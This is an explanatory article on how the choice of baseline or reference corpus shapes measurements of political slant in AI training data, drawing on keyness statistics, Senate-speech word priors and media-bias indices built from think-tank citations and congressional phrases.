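# Choosing reference corpora and baselines when measuring slant in AI training data

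## Why a measure of slant needs a comparison

Political slant in AI training data is the tendency of the text used to train a language model to favour one side of politics, or one side of a particular policy question. Researchers measure it by comparing that text with a baseline, which may be a general collection of English, the speeches of legislators, the answers of survey respondents, the views of experts, or an even split between two sides. The same documents can appear left-leaning against one baseline and right-leaning against another, even when both calculations are correct.

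Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text in two broad phases. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, the developer uses much smaller sets of example dialogues and preferences to shape how the model answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence for one model, OLMo 3. The model first trains on a broad web collection called Dolma 3, then on a smaller, more heavily filtered set. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, it still predicts the next token, but on tasks in dialogue form. After that, it learns which answers people prefer.

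Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* that many commercial developers disclose very little about their training sets, sometimes not even the size. Research on slant in training data therefore relies on open corpora, which anyone can download and inspect, such as Dolma, RedPajama, C4, the Pile and RefinedWeb. Even then, the corpus may not match the model's actual training data. Only two of the eight models that Xu and colleagues examined were trained on exactly the corpus under study. For most of the others, the researchers used an open corpus as a substitute.

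Slant in AI matters partly because people use chatbots to think about politics. Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate that about 13% of eligible UK voters may have consulted a chatbot when deciding how to vote. The subject has also become partisan. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recount that Elon Musk blamed "woke" training data for left-wing bias in AI and that Donald Trump issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while prominent Democrats have objected to biases that models may pick up from human text. The order names two principles for language models, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", which the White House budget office (OMB) began implementing in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). A letter from the Department of Energy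 (2026) states that federal agencies must enforce both when they buy language models. Enforcing neutrality requires a way to tell a neutral model from a slanted one.

### Slant as a signed difference

Slant here means the signed difference between a text, corpus or model and a stated baseline, usually on a left-right scale or on one policy issue. The baseline is whatever the researcher compares the text, corpus or model with. Positive and negative values indicate opposite political directions. Zero means no difference from the baseline, so a text that scores zero can still be political.

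The word "slant" also does not imply blame. Ceron and colleagues prefer the term "stance", meaning consistent support for or opposition to a policy, because readers often assume that "bias" needs correcting. They do not argue that training data should contain equal amounts of left and right.

In *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, the economists Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) argue for defining slant as a difference, starting from three reports of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News opened with US forces killing at least 54 Iraqis. The New York Times put the figure at "as many as 54" and added that Iraqis disputed it. Al Jazeera reported that the only corpses at the hospital were those of civilians. All three reports could be accurate, but they leave very different impressions.

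In their definition, every outlet has a policy for turning facts into reports. Roughly, one policy lies to the right of another if a reader who expected the second would tend to shift her beliefs rightward when the outlet switched to the first. This orders the two policies but doesn't locate a centre.

Slant has a natural zero in one case, when an outlet reports a plain fact that it could report falsely. Truthful reporting is then the zero, and it makes sense to ask how far the outlet departs from it. But an outlet that can print only some of the facts has no uniquely truthful way to choose among them, and Gentzkow and colleagues conclude that even a "centrist" selection rule, or a habit of endorsing both parties equally often, "has no special normative status". This matters for training data because a training corpus is largely a selection of documents. Single documents may contain falsehoods,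 which can be judged by a standard of accuracy, but most of what people call the slant of a corpus concerns which documents it contains and in what proportion.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, draw on political philosophy to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that moderate views are a political position too, and that declining to take a side tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They still think neutrality is worth approximating, and borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that it can be a matter of degree. That seems right, but a degree of neutrality is a distance from some baseline, so anyone who calls one corpus more neutral than another has already picked a baseline, even if they don't name it.

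### Four kinds of baseline

A *descriptive* baseline records what some population says or thinks. Puglisi and Snyder (2015), in *The Balanced US Press*, compare newspapers' endorsements on state ballot propositions with how citizens then voted, so zero on their scale is the state's median voter. A newspaper that endorses the conservative side of a measure when most voters choose the liberal side is to the right of that voter. They warn that this gives little information about where the newspaper stands relative to the median voter of the whole country. A study that uses "the public" as its baseline therefore has to specify which public it means. Xu and colleagues compare the same models' answers with four descriptive baselines: all survey respondents, Democrats, Republicans and the justices of the Supreme Court.

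A source can differ from a population's views without lacking objectivity. *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn*, a critique of Tim Groseclose's book on the American media, makes this point about a measure that takes the centre of American political views as its zero. Such a measure detects disagreement between the media and their audience. The critique compares this disagreement to the mismatch between a firm's staff and the population, which is real but needs more evidence to be called discrimination.

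A *normative* baseline is a written standard of neutrality or accuracy that the text or the model is checked against. The two federal principles are one example. Another is the set of reference answers that OpenAI wrote in advance to illustrate its own standards of objectivity, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in language models, builds the standard into its definition of bias as a systematic deviation from a distribution of "intended, justified, or normatively fair responses". The difficulty is that somebody has to decide which responses are justified, and two sensible people may write different standards.

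A *relative* baseline is another corpus or model. Comparing A with a baseline B shows whether A leans further than B, but not where the middle is. This is the most modest of the comparisons and perhaps the easiest to defend, though both A and B may be far from what a reader would call balanced.

A *symmetric* baseline requires equal treatment of two sides, or equal numbers of each. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applies one to chatbots by giving a model a request from each of two opposing political perspectives and comparing the answers. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, observes that studies of how the media treat Democratic and Republican candidates are relatively easy because balanced coverage offers "a straightforward comparative baseline", and that research has concentrated on partisan bias as a result. Issues without two clear sides get less attention.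 Symmetry can also produce false balance, where a weak claim gets as much space as a strong one.

These standards can disagree about a single case. Thomas Kelly, in his book *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the counterexample of a basketball referee who always gets one kind of foul wrong, for both teams alike. This referee is biased on Kelly's account. The reviewer finds that plainly mistaken, because the referee is incompetent but favours nobody. Measurement doesn't require deciding who is right about the meaning of "bias". The referee scores far from zero against the rulebook (a normative baseline) and exactly zero against equal treatment of the teams (a symmetric one).

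A corpus could represent the web perfectly, and so match a descriptive baseline, but still fail a normative one, such as a written standard of fairness. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) summarises a similar distinction that Danks and London drew in 2017 between statistical, moral and legal bias. A sample can represent a population accurately, and so be statistically unbiased, but still lead to decisions that breach moral or legal norms, because the population itself has a history of unequal treatment.

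### An invented example: the carbon tax

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher draws documents at random from a training corpus and finds 1,000 that take a side on a carbon tax, with 600 in favour and 400 opposed. The researcher has four baselines to compare this split with.

| Baseline | Kind | Share in favour | Slant of the corpus | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Symmetric | 50% | +10 points | Do both sides get the same number of documents? |
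| Wire-service sample | Relative | 55% | +5 points | Does the corpus favour the tax more than news-agency copy does? |
| Public survey | Descriptive | 65% | −5 points | Does the corpus match what the public thinks? |
| Panel of economists | Normative, if expert opinion is the standard | 90% | −30 points | Does the corpus match informed judgement? |

A plus sign means the corpus favours the tax more than the baseline does. If support for a carbon tax counts as the left-leaning position, the corpus leans left of an equal split and of the wire service, and right of the public and the economists. Someone who wanted to report a lean in either direction could therefore do so by choosing the baseline.

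The survey counts people, while the corpus counts documents. Since a few prolific writers can produce many documents, there is no strong reason to expect the two shares to match. The economists' 90% describes what economists think. Using it as a standard of accuracy assumes that economists are the right judges, which is more plausible for a tax's effect on emissions than for whether its costs are fair.

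Baselines also have sampling error. If the wire-service sample contained only 200 documents with a stance, the 95% interval around the difference of 5 points would run from about −2.5 to +12.5, so the researcher could not be sure of the sign.

Lin, Bagrow and Lazer (2011), in *More Voices Than Ever?*, write the baseline into the formula itself. They studied how often news outlets and blogs mention members of each party in the US Congress, and their slant score is a log-odds ratio:

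θ = ln [ (k / (n − k)) ÷ (p / (1 − p)) ]

Here n is the number of mentions, k is the number that go to one party, and p is that party's expected share under the baseline. The carbon-tax documents score +0.41 against the equal split, +0.20 against the wire service, −0.21 against the survey and −1.79 against the economists. Changing the baseline adds the same constant to every score, so the gap between two corpora does not change.

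The choice of baseline can change which of two corpora counts as less slanted, even though the gap between them stays the same. In a second invented corpus, 52% of documents favour the tax, 8 points below the first. The second corpus is less slanted than the first when the baseline is an equal split (2 points away, compared with 10), but more slanted when the baseline is the public survey (13 points away, compared with 5).

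About 60% of the legislators that Lin and colleagues studied were Democrats. With that share as the baseline, news outlets and blogs both leaned Republican in their overall coverage, but with a 50-50 baseline both leaned Democratic. In coverage of the House of Representatives, news scored −0.02 and blogs −0.11 on the first baseline. Moving to 50-50 adds about 0.4 to each score, which leaves blogs closer to zero than news. Changing the baseline can therefore change which source is more biased, but not which one leans further left.

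### Data, answers and perceptions

The measurements so far have been of documents. Suppose a model trained on the carbon-tax corpus supports the tax in 80 of 100 test conversations, and 30% of its users describe it as left-leaning. These numbers are also invented. The 60% describes the data, the 80% describes the model's answers, and the 30% describes how its users perceive it. None of these figures follows from the others.

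A model may not reproduce the proportions of views in its training text. It might give the majority view every time, set out both positions, or decline to answer, and post-training can push it towards any of these. Ceron and colleagues therefore measure data and model separately. They classify the stance of sampled documents, and they repeatedly put statements from European voting-advice questionnaires to the models in different wordings. The two sets of stances tend to be correlated, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not establish that changing the data would produce a matching change in the model.

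A model's slant also depends on what it is asked. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, finds that models look left-leaning on a Swiss policy questionnaire and centrist when they vote on real Swiss referendums. Barmettler attributes the difference to the instrument, because the questionnaire contains abstract questions and the referendums involve concrete decisions. That may well explain most of the difference, but the baseline changed too. It was elected members of parliament for the questionnaire, and actual results and party recommendations for the referendums.

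Users' perception of a model's slant can change while the model stays the same. DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with the same version of ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of it. Some participants first read a short message warning that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards sources from the opposing party. Among both Democrats and Republicans, those who saw the warning were more likely to call ChatGPT biased against their side. The conversations also changed their minds 23% less with the plain warning, and 28% less with a stronger version that also pictured OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from the other party. A user's rating of slant therefore depends partly on the user, including what they have recently heard about AI, and a developer who rebalanced a corpus might see no change in these ratings.

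## Comparing word frequencies with a reference corpus

Unlike the method in the carbon-tax example, comparing word frequencies doesn't require documents already sorted by stance. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, count how often each word occurs in a target corpus and in a reference corpus, which serves as the baseline. A word's keyness is a statistical measure of how much more or less often it occurs in the target than in the reference. The words with the highest keyness are the target's keywords.

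What keywords show depends on which two corpora are compared. *Measuring Keyness*, a digital humanities paper, lists some common pairings. Comparing one text with a collection shows what the text is about, and comparing a specialised field with general English shows the field's terminology. Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers on a single topic shows how each side frames that topic. Of these comparisons, the last is the closest to measuring slant.

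### How keyness works

Pojanapunya and Watson Todd (2021), in *The influence of the benchmark corpus on keyword analysis*, describe the usual procedure. Software counts every word form in both corpora, computes a statistic for each word and ranks the words by it. The researcher then picks a cutoff, often the top 100, and interprets the words above it. The most common statistic is the log-likelihood, G². For a single word it is

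G² = 2 × [ a ln(a / E₁) + b ln(b / E₂) ]

E₁ = c(a + b) / (c + d)

E₂ = d(a + b) / (c + d)

Here a and b are the word's counts in the target and reference corpora, c and d are the total numbers of words in those corpora, and ln is the natural logarithm. E₁ and E₂ are the counts expected if the word were equally common in both. If a or b is zero, its term is zero. G² is never negative, so the researcher has to compare a/c with b/d to see which corpus uses the word more. A G² above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, meaning that if the word were equally common in both corpora and each occurrence were independent of the others, chance would produce a value that high about one time in twenty.

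G² measures how strong the evidence is that two rates differ. It does not measure how far apart they are. Suppose a word occurs 125 times per million words in the target and 100 times per million in the reference:

| Size of each corpus | Count in target | Count in reference | G² | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 125 | 100 | 2.8 | 0.22 |
| 10 million words | 1,250 | 1,000 | 27.8 | 0.22 |
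| 100 million words | 12,500 | 10,000 | 278 | 0.22 |

The rates are the same in every row, but G² grows in proportion to the size of the corpora, so an insignificant difference becomes an overwhelmingly significant one. The log ratio, ln(125/100), doesn't change. It is an effect size, a measure of how large a difference is. Any claim about slant needs an effect size, because a significant result in a very large corpus may describe a difference too small to matter.

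Real text also breaks the assumption of independence, because a word that occurs once in a document tends to occur there again. Pojanapunya and Watson Todd compared 400 research articles in applied linguistics with a second set gathered in the same way. The comparison still produced 68 keywords at a threshold of 38.4, which words should almost never reach by chance. The top keywords included "chat", "stance" and "anxiety", probably because some articles dealt with those subjects at length.

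Effect sizes, by contrast, can exaggerate the importance of rare words. A word that occurs three times in one corpus and once in another has a large log ratio, but the difference may be due to chance. The two kinds of statistic can therefore produce very different word lists. Gabrielatos and Marchi found almost no overlap between the lists in a 2012 comparison cited by Pojanapunya and Watson Todd.

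### One corpus, two references

In another invented example, a target corpus contains "undocumented immigrant" 300 times and "illegal immigrant" 200 times. If the American left prefers the first term and the right prefers the second, a positive log ratio means the target leans left of the reference.

| Corpus | "Undocumented" | "Illegal" | Ratio | Target's log ratio against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
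| Target | 300 | 200 | 1.5 | |
| Reference A | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 | ln(1.5 / 4) = −0.98 |
| Reference B | 500 | 4,000 | 0.125 | ln(1.5 / 0.125) = +2.48 |

The target leans right of A and left of B, and small counts don't explain either result. The standard error of each log ratio is the square root of the summed reciprocals of its four counts, about 0.10 in both cases, so the 95% intervals run from −1.17 to −0.79 and from +2.28 to +2.69. More data would narrow both intervals but not bring them closer together, because the gap of 3.47 between the two results is the difference between A and B.

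If the researcher merges the references, the result depends on their relative sizes. Together they contain 4,500 uses of "undocumented immigrant" and 5,000 of "illegal immigrant", which puts the target at +0.51. If the researcher first cuts B to a tenth of its size, the merged reference puts the target at −0.66. A general reference corpus is also a mixture, in proportions its compilers chose. Those proportions may work well for describing English, but they don't necessarily give a suitable balance between two political terms.

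### A prior made from background text

Political scientists have a method that deals with the rare-word problem. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) looked for the words that separated Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion in 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's rate of using each word from the other's, common words ranked highest, with "to" appearing strongly Democratic and "the" strongly Republican. When they used log-odds ratios instead, obscure words such as "bankruptcy" ranked highest. They attribute both failures to sampling variation, which is largest for common words on the first measure and for rare words on the second.

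Their remedy adds some background text to both sides before comparing them. For one word and two groups of text, i and j, the estimate is

δ = ln [ (yᵢ + α) / (nᵢ + α₀ − yᵢ − α) ] − ln [ (yⱼ + α) / (nⱼ + α₀ − yⱼ − α) ]

where yᵢ and yⱼ are the word's counts in the two groups, and nᵢ and nⱼ are the groups' total word counts. The other two symbols describe the prior, meaning what the researcher assumes before looking at the data. α₀ is the prior's size in words, and α is the part of it that consists of this word, so α = α₀ × p, where p is the word's share of some background corpus. The effect is roughly that of having already read α₀ words of background text in each group. The variance of the estimate and the resulting score are approximately

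σ² ≈ 1 / (yᵢ + α) + 1 / (yⱼ + α)

z = δ / σ

A rare word has a large σ and so a small z. A common word gets a large z only if its use differs clearly between the two groups, because the prior already contains many instances of it. In the abortion speeches, using the prior removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the top twenty Republican words, and their replacements included "infant", "brutal" and "brain". Since z still grows with the amount of text, δ belongs next to it in any report.

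The prior is itself a background corpus, so choosing a prior also means choosing a reference. Monroe and colleagues used Senate speech on all topics and expected general word frequencies from another source to give similar results. That expectation is reasonable when both groups are large compared with the prior, or about equal in size, but it can be badly wrong when one group is small.

Suppose a word occurs 20 times in a target of 100,000 words and 1,000 times in a comparison corpus of 10 million. The target's rate is double, a log ratio of +0.69. With a prior of 1 million words added to each, δ is +0.39 if the word occurs 150 times per million in the background text, but −0.94 if it occurs 20 times per million. The sign flips in the second case because the prior pulls the target's rate most of the way to the background rate but barely changes the comparison corpus's rate. With a prior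 of only 10,000 words from the same second background, δ is +0.61. A researcher comparing a small post-training set with a large pretraining corpus should therefore keep the prior small relative to the post-training set and try more than one source for it.

### Experiments on the choice of reference

Linguists have tested how much the choice of reference corpus matters, mostly on short texts or small collections. In "In Search of a Bad Reference Corpus" (2009), Mike Scott, who wrote the keyword program WordSmith, looked for a reference poor enough to give useless results. The target texts were a profile of a book and an extract from a doctor-patient conversation. According to Pojanapunya and Watson Todd's summary of an earlier version, Scott first compared these texts with 22 random samples of different sizes from the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of British English.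 Sample size had very little effect. Scott then used Shakespeare's works as a deliberately absurd reference and still judged the keywords reasonable.

Genre made more difference. Scott compared the book profile with nine sections of the British National Corpus, such as prose fiction and spoken discussions. Between 20% and 70% of the keywords in one list also appeared in another. *Word Frequency and Keyword Extraction*, Deegan's report on the seminar where Scott presented the work, records the conclusion that a small but mixed reference did better than larger, more uniform ones.

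Scott's test favors agreement between lists, which makes it a sensible way to find a reference that is odd in general, but it would not expose a lean that all the references share. Scott also acknowledges, in an abstract in Methods Network's *Word frequency and keyword extraction*, that deciding which keywords are useful involves considerable subjectivity.

Goh (2011) used Sherlock Holmes stories as the target corpus and varied the reference corpus in size, genre, period and variety of English (British or American). Pojanapunya and Watson Todd report that differences in genre and period significantly changed the number of keywords. Goh did not check whether the keywords themselves changed, so the experiment can't show whether a different reference corpus would have given a reader a different idea of the stories.

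Pojanapunya and Watson Todd compared 400 applied linguistics articles, totaling 2.8 million words, with five reference corpora: a similar set of articles, articles from related fields, articles from the sciences, transcripts of spoken academic English, and the British National Corpus. The top-100 keyword lists from any two comparisons shared 38.4 words on average, and only three words appeared in all five lists.

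Most of that drop comes from the similar set of articles, which could not reveal the subject of applied linguistics because it shared that subject. The published overlaps imply that the other four lists had 40 words in common. Words such as "students", "language", "vocabulary" and "proficiency" stood out against all four references. These words identify the articles' main subject, but much of the rest of the list changed with the reference. Pronouns such as "they" and "she" stood out against science articles, and prepositions stood out against speech.

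Geluso and Hirch (2019), in *The reference corpus matters*, found a similar pattern with two collections of applied linguistics research. A reference corpus closely similar to these texts highlighted technical terms and researchers' names, while newspapers and fiction highlighted the general concerns of the field. The WordSmith manual page *thinking about keyness* illustrates this with an apple. The apple may turn out to be unusually sweet when compared with other apples. Its roundness and thin skin stand out against a mixture of fruit, and the fact that it is a fruit stands out against cars and carpets.

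According to the same page, the choice of reference usually makes little difference if the significance threshold is strict enough, such as p = 0.000001. The 2021 experiment gives reason to doubt this, because even at a far stricter threshold, the number of keywords ranged from 68 when the reference was the similar articles to 1,177 when it was speech.

The robust part of these results is less useful for measuring political slant than the rest. If references A and B were both samples of general news, comparing a target full of immigration stories with either one would probably show that the target was about immigration. The two comparisons would still give different answers about whether its choice of terms leaned left or right. Pojanapunya and Watson Todd suggest that a general corpus gives the most neutral description of a target, because their comparison with the British National Corpus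 did not single out any particular aspect of the articles. They checked 254 linguistic features, such as the share of prepositions and words about education, and neutrality across these features does not imply political neutrality.

### Genre, date and topic as false slant

Many differences between two corpora have nothing to do with politics but can still look political in a list of words, most plainly differences in genre. In *Keyness across Texts*, a message to a mailing list for corpus linguists, a researcher describes comparing medical abstracts with the *Wall Street Journal*. Verbs such as "be" and "observed" came out as keywords because scientists write that way. It is easy to see that genre explains these keywords, but harder when the term is politically contested. American immigration statutes use the word "alien", so a corpus could look right-leaning on immigration merely because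 it contains many court opinions.

The reference corpus's date matters because political vocabulary changes, sometimes quickly. The British National Corpus dates from 1994, so almost any recent controversy will look overrepresented in a target corpus compared with it. The party associated with a word can also change. Monroe and colleagues tracked "vote" in Senate speeches on judicial nominations. Democrats demanded votes under President Clinton, when Republicans were blocking nominees. The parties swapped roles under President Bush, and the word became associated with Republicans. A reference corpus from the wrong few years could therefore reverse a text's apparent slant.

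Topic can create a difference even where two corpora use language identically. Suppose that stories about the border use "illegal immigrant" four times as often as "undocumented immigrant", and that stories about universities do the reverse. Two invented corpora both follow this pattern exactly, but the first has more border stories. The cells give uses of "undocumented" and then of "illegal":

| Corpus | Border stories | University stories | All stories |
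|---|---|---|---|
| First | 160 to 640 | 160 to 40 | 320 to 680 |
| Second | 40 to 160 | 640 to 160 | 680 to 320 |

Over all stories, the first corpus has a log ratio of −1.51 against the second, an apparently strong lean to the right, but within each topic the log ratio is zero. This is why Monroe and colleagues call sorting speeches by topic "a crucial prior step" for their purposes. They also ran a related method on senators' speeches congratulating sports teams, where they expected no partisan difference, and found only a handful of words with very slight leanings. This check takes little work, and a slant measure that shows a clear partisan difference in such speeches probably has a problem.

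Whether to control for topic depends on the kind of slant being measured. An outlet that covers the border every day and universities once a year may be slanted in its choice of subjects, and a comparison within topics would miss that. Reporting results with and without the topic control separates the choice of subject from the choice of words. Matched control corpora hold date and genre fixed as well as topic.

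Paul Baker's study of fox hunting combined the two kinds of comparison. As Methods Network records, Baker took 130,000 words of House of Commons debate from 2002 and 2003 and compared speakers who supported a ban with those who opposed it. Topic, date and setting were much the same on both sides. Baker also compared the whole debate with general British English. In Deegan's account, Baker recommended using several references and warned that focusing on differences can hide what the two sides share.

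### From short texts to web-scale corpora

The targets in these experiments ranged from a single text to a few million words, while pretraining corpora can run to trillions of tokens. The experiments also didn't measure political slant, so applying their results to slant in training data takes some extrapolation.

The finding that a reference corpus's size matters little probably does apply to AI training data, because once a reference is large enough to give stable word rates, adding more of the same mixture changes almost nothing. The effects of genre and period should apply too, since they come from a corpus's contents and adding more of the same kind of data doesn't dilute them. If anything, they are harder to control on the web, where a document's date and genre are often unknown.

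Significance tests become close to useless on corpora as large as AI training sets. If a word occurs 100.1 times per million in one corpus of a trillion words and 100 times per million in another of the same size, G² is about 50, far above the usual threshold, for a difference of a tenth of one percent. Repetition makes this worse, because a phrase in the footer of a large website may occur a million times even though one person wrote it once. One response is to count the documents or websites that contain a word instead of its occurrences. Pojanapunya's *Comparing Frequency and Dispersion Keywords* describes a version that looks for words found in significantly more texts of the target than of the reference, though questions remain about how well it works with few texts. Web data has enough texts to avoid that problem, but near-copies of a document would still need to be removed first.

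The stable finding about subject matter is much less useful for a web-scale corpus, which covers nearly every subject. Comparing such a corpus with a general reference mostly yields keywords that reflect its mix of sources, which may have more shopping pages or less fiction than the reference. Narrower comparisons are more promising. A researcher can take pairs of terms for the same thing, as in the immigration example, and compare the ratio of their frequencies within one topic, genre and year. Even then, the counts include text that criticizes a term, such as an essay urging newspapers to stop writing "illegal immigrant".

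Keyness also doesn't measure political direction. In the immigration example, the direction came from an assumption about which side prefers which term. Phrase indices built from congressional speech replace that assumption by counting how often each party's legislators use each phrase.

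## The speech of legislators as the yardstick

Legislators' public votes show roughly where they stand, and the *Congressional Record*, the published transcript of debates in the US Congress, shows how they talk. A researcher can combine the two to learn which expressions go with which politics, and then look for those expressions in a newspaper, a corpus or a chatbot's answers.

### Think tanks as a bridge between newspapers and Congress

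This approach began with citations of think tanks. Groseclose and Milyo (2005), in *A Measure of Media Bias*, counted how often 20 American news outlets cited about 200 think tanks and policy groups, and how often members of Congress cited the same groups in their speeches. They measured the members' politics using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal lobbying group that scores voting records from 0 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). If a newspaper cites one think tank twice as often as another, it gets roughly the ADA score of a member who cites them in the same ratio. They left out editorials and any citations that criticised a group or gave it a label such as "conservative".

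Their model gives each think tank two numbers, a and b. When a member with ADA score x cites a think tank, the probability that it is think tank j is

P(j) = exp(aⱼ + bⱼx) / Σₖ exp(aₖ + bₖx)

Here a is the think tank's general appeal, such as a reputation for good research, and b is how fast its appeal grows as the person citing it becomes more liberal. The same formula applies to news outlets, except that x is unknown, so the researchers looked for the x that best fit the outlet's citations. They estimated b at 0.038 for the Brookings Institution and 0.026 for the more conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI). The difference implies that the ratio of Brookings to AEI citations is about 2.3 times as high for the average Democrat (ADA score 84.3) as for the average Republican (16.1).

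Groseclose and Milyo also needed a centre to say which outlets lean left. They call choosing one "a little more arbitrary" than the scoring, and note that by world standards nearly all the outlets might be right of centre. They took the average ADA score of the House and Senate from 1995 to 1999, weighted senators by their states' populations and added imaginary liberal members for Washington, D.C., which has no vote in Congress. The result was 50.1, and 18 of the 20 outlets were to the left of it. The New York Times scored 73.7, Fox News' *Special Report* 39.7 and the news pages of the Wall Street Journal, surprisingly, 85.1.

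They also report the averages for 1975–94, a more liberal period, and the median member of each chamber. Setting the outlets' scores against each of these possible centres gives:

| Centre | ADA score | Outlets to its right | *Special Report* | New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House median, 1995–99 | 40.6 | 2 of 20 | 0.9 right | 33.1 left |
| Mean of both chambers, 1995–99 | 50.1 | 2 of 20 | 10.4 right | 23.6 left |
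| Mean of both chambers, 1975–94 | 54.0 | 2 of 20 | 14.3 right | 19.7 left |
| Senate median, 1995–99 | 58.2 | 5 of 20 | 18.5 right | 15.5 left |

Most outlets lean left in every row. But *Special Report* is almost exactly centrist by the House median, and further from the centre than the New York Times by the Senate median. Even moving the centre from 50.1 to 54.0 drops *Special Report* from fifth to fifteenth in the ranking of most centrist outlets.

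### Do journalists and legislators cite for the same reasons?

The formula uses the same a for journalists and legislators, which assumes that a think tank's non-political appeal is equal for both. Nyhan (2012) argues in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?* that this is unlikely. Reporters may look for technical expertise where politicians look for support, and more of the recognised experts may work at left-of-centre groups. Conservative groups may also put more effort into lobbying Congress than into seeking press coverage. In either case, the difference would wrongly appear as liberal bias in the model's results.

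A rough calculation shows how sensitive the results are to this assumption. Suppose the model contained only Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute, and journalists' ratio of Brookings citations to AEI citations was twice that of legislators with the same politics, only because the journalists rated Brookings' research more highly. The model would place those journalists about 58 points too far left (ln 2 / 0.012). The actual model has 50 groups or clusters of groups, which would dilute an error about one of them, but not an advantage that liberal groups shared.

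In the raw counts, news outlets cited the Council on Foreign Relations 403 times and legislators cited it 45 times, while outlets cited the National Taxpayers Union 63 times and legislators cited it 566 times. According to VoxEU, the political scientist John Gasper found that the liberal bias essentially disappears when the National Taxpayers Union is excluded. It is a serious weakness that the result depends so heavily on one group in 200.

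Groseclose and Milyo had anticipated part of this. They argue that differences in citing habits could bias the scores in either direction, and mention other researchers who thought the method made the media look too conservative. When they controlled for signs of scholarly quality, such as staff with the title "fellow", the average outlet's score moved by less than three points, while the gap between the average outlet and their centre was 12.5 points. Nyhan replies that these are poor signs of quality because they put the Family Research Council, a conservative advocacy group, in the same category as the RAND Corporation.

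They also defend where they place the centre by pointing out that three of the four moderators in the 2004 presidential and vice-presidential debates came from the three outlets they had found most centrist. Both campaigns agreed to these moderators, which they take as evidence that the outlets were not biased. This is suggestive at best, because campaigns also care about a moderator's fame and manner.

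Groseclose later defended these scores on different grounds, saying that they agreed with the phrase index in *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro 2010). Nyhan found that the agreement depended on which newspaper he left out. Across the six outlets that both teams scored, the correlation was 0.36. It rose to 0.94 without the Wall Street Journal, whose phrase score Groseclose thought unreliable, and fell to −0.90 when only the Washington Times was dropped. Six outlets are too few to settle whether the two measures agree, but Nyhan still considers the phrase index a better starting point than think tanks.

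### How the phrase index works

Gentzkow and Shapiro drew their partisan vocabulary from the *Congressional Record* for 2005. They removed very common words, reduced the rest to their stems and counted every two-word and three-word phrase by speaker. They then dropped phrases that newspapers almost never print, such as "yield the remainder of my time", along with extremely common ones.

For each remaining phrase they computed Pearson's chi-squared, a close relative of the G² used for keyness:

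χ² = N (r·D′ − d·R′)² / [ (r + d)(r + R′)(d + D′)(R′ + D′) ]

Here r and d are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, R′ and D′ are the parties' counts for all other phrases of the same length, and N is the sum of all four. The published formula omits N, which doesn't affect the ranking. If the parties speak roughly the same amount and the phrase is a very small part of their speech, χ² is close to (r − d)² / (r + d).

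Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and Democrats said it 35 times, which gives the phrase a score of about 272. "Estate tax", another name for the same tax, scores about 92, with 46 Republican uses and 195 Democratic ones. A phrase used just once, by a Republican, scores only 1, although its ratio of Republican to Democratic uses is infinite. Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length.

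The next step turns phrases into a scale. Each member of Congress gets an ideology score y, which is George W. Bush's share of the two-party vote in the member's state or district in 2004. For each phrase, a regression across members estimates how its share of their partisan vocabulary, f, changes with y:

f = a + b·y

A positive b means that members from more Republican places use the phrase more. A newspaper's score is then the value of y that best explains its phrase use:

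ŷ = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

where the sums run over all 1,000 phrases and f is now the newspaper's own share for each phrase.

In an invented example with only two phrases, suppose a member uses "death tax" 1 + 8y times and "estate tax" 9 − 8y times per thousand partisan phrases, where y is Bush's share of the vote in the member's district. A newspaper that uses "death tax" 4 times and "estate tax" 6 times per thousand scores [8 × (4 − 1) − 8 × (6 − 9)] / (64 + 64) = 0.375. It uses the two phrases at the same rates as a member from a district where Bush won 37.5% of the vote.

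Gentzkow and Shapiro scored 433 daily newspapers in this way. The results agree only moderately with other evidence. For members of Congress, the index correlated at 0.61 with their known ideology scores, so about 63% of its variation was noise. For newspapers, it correlated at 0.40 with readers' ratings of political leaning.

The sample excludes one newspaper, the Chicago Defender, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the mean. The Defender is a Black newspaper, and much of its score came from the phrase "African American", which Democrats in Congress use far more than Republicans do. The index therefore counted whom the paper writes about as slant. A training corpus with many documents from Black communities would have the same problem.

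### What zero means on a congressional scale

Gentzkow and Shapiro state that their index compares newspapers with each other, "though not to a benchmark of 'true' or 'unbiased' reporting". To judge whether the press as a whole was biased, they used a separate baseline, the slant that would earn each newspaper the most profit given its readers' politics, and found that the average newspaper was close to that baseline. Other researchers have since added a zero point to phrase indices, usually where a text resembles one party's speech as much as the other's, which is the midpoint of a particular Congress.

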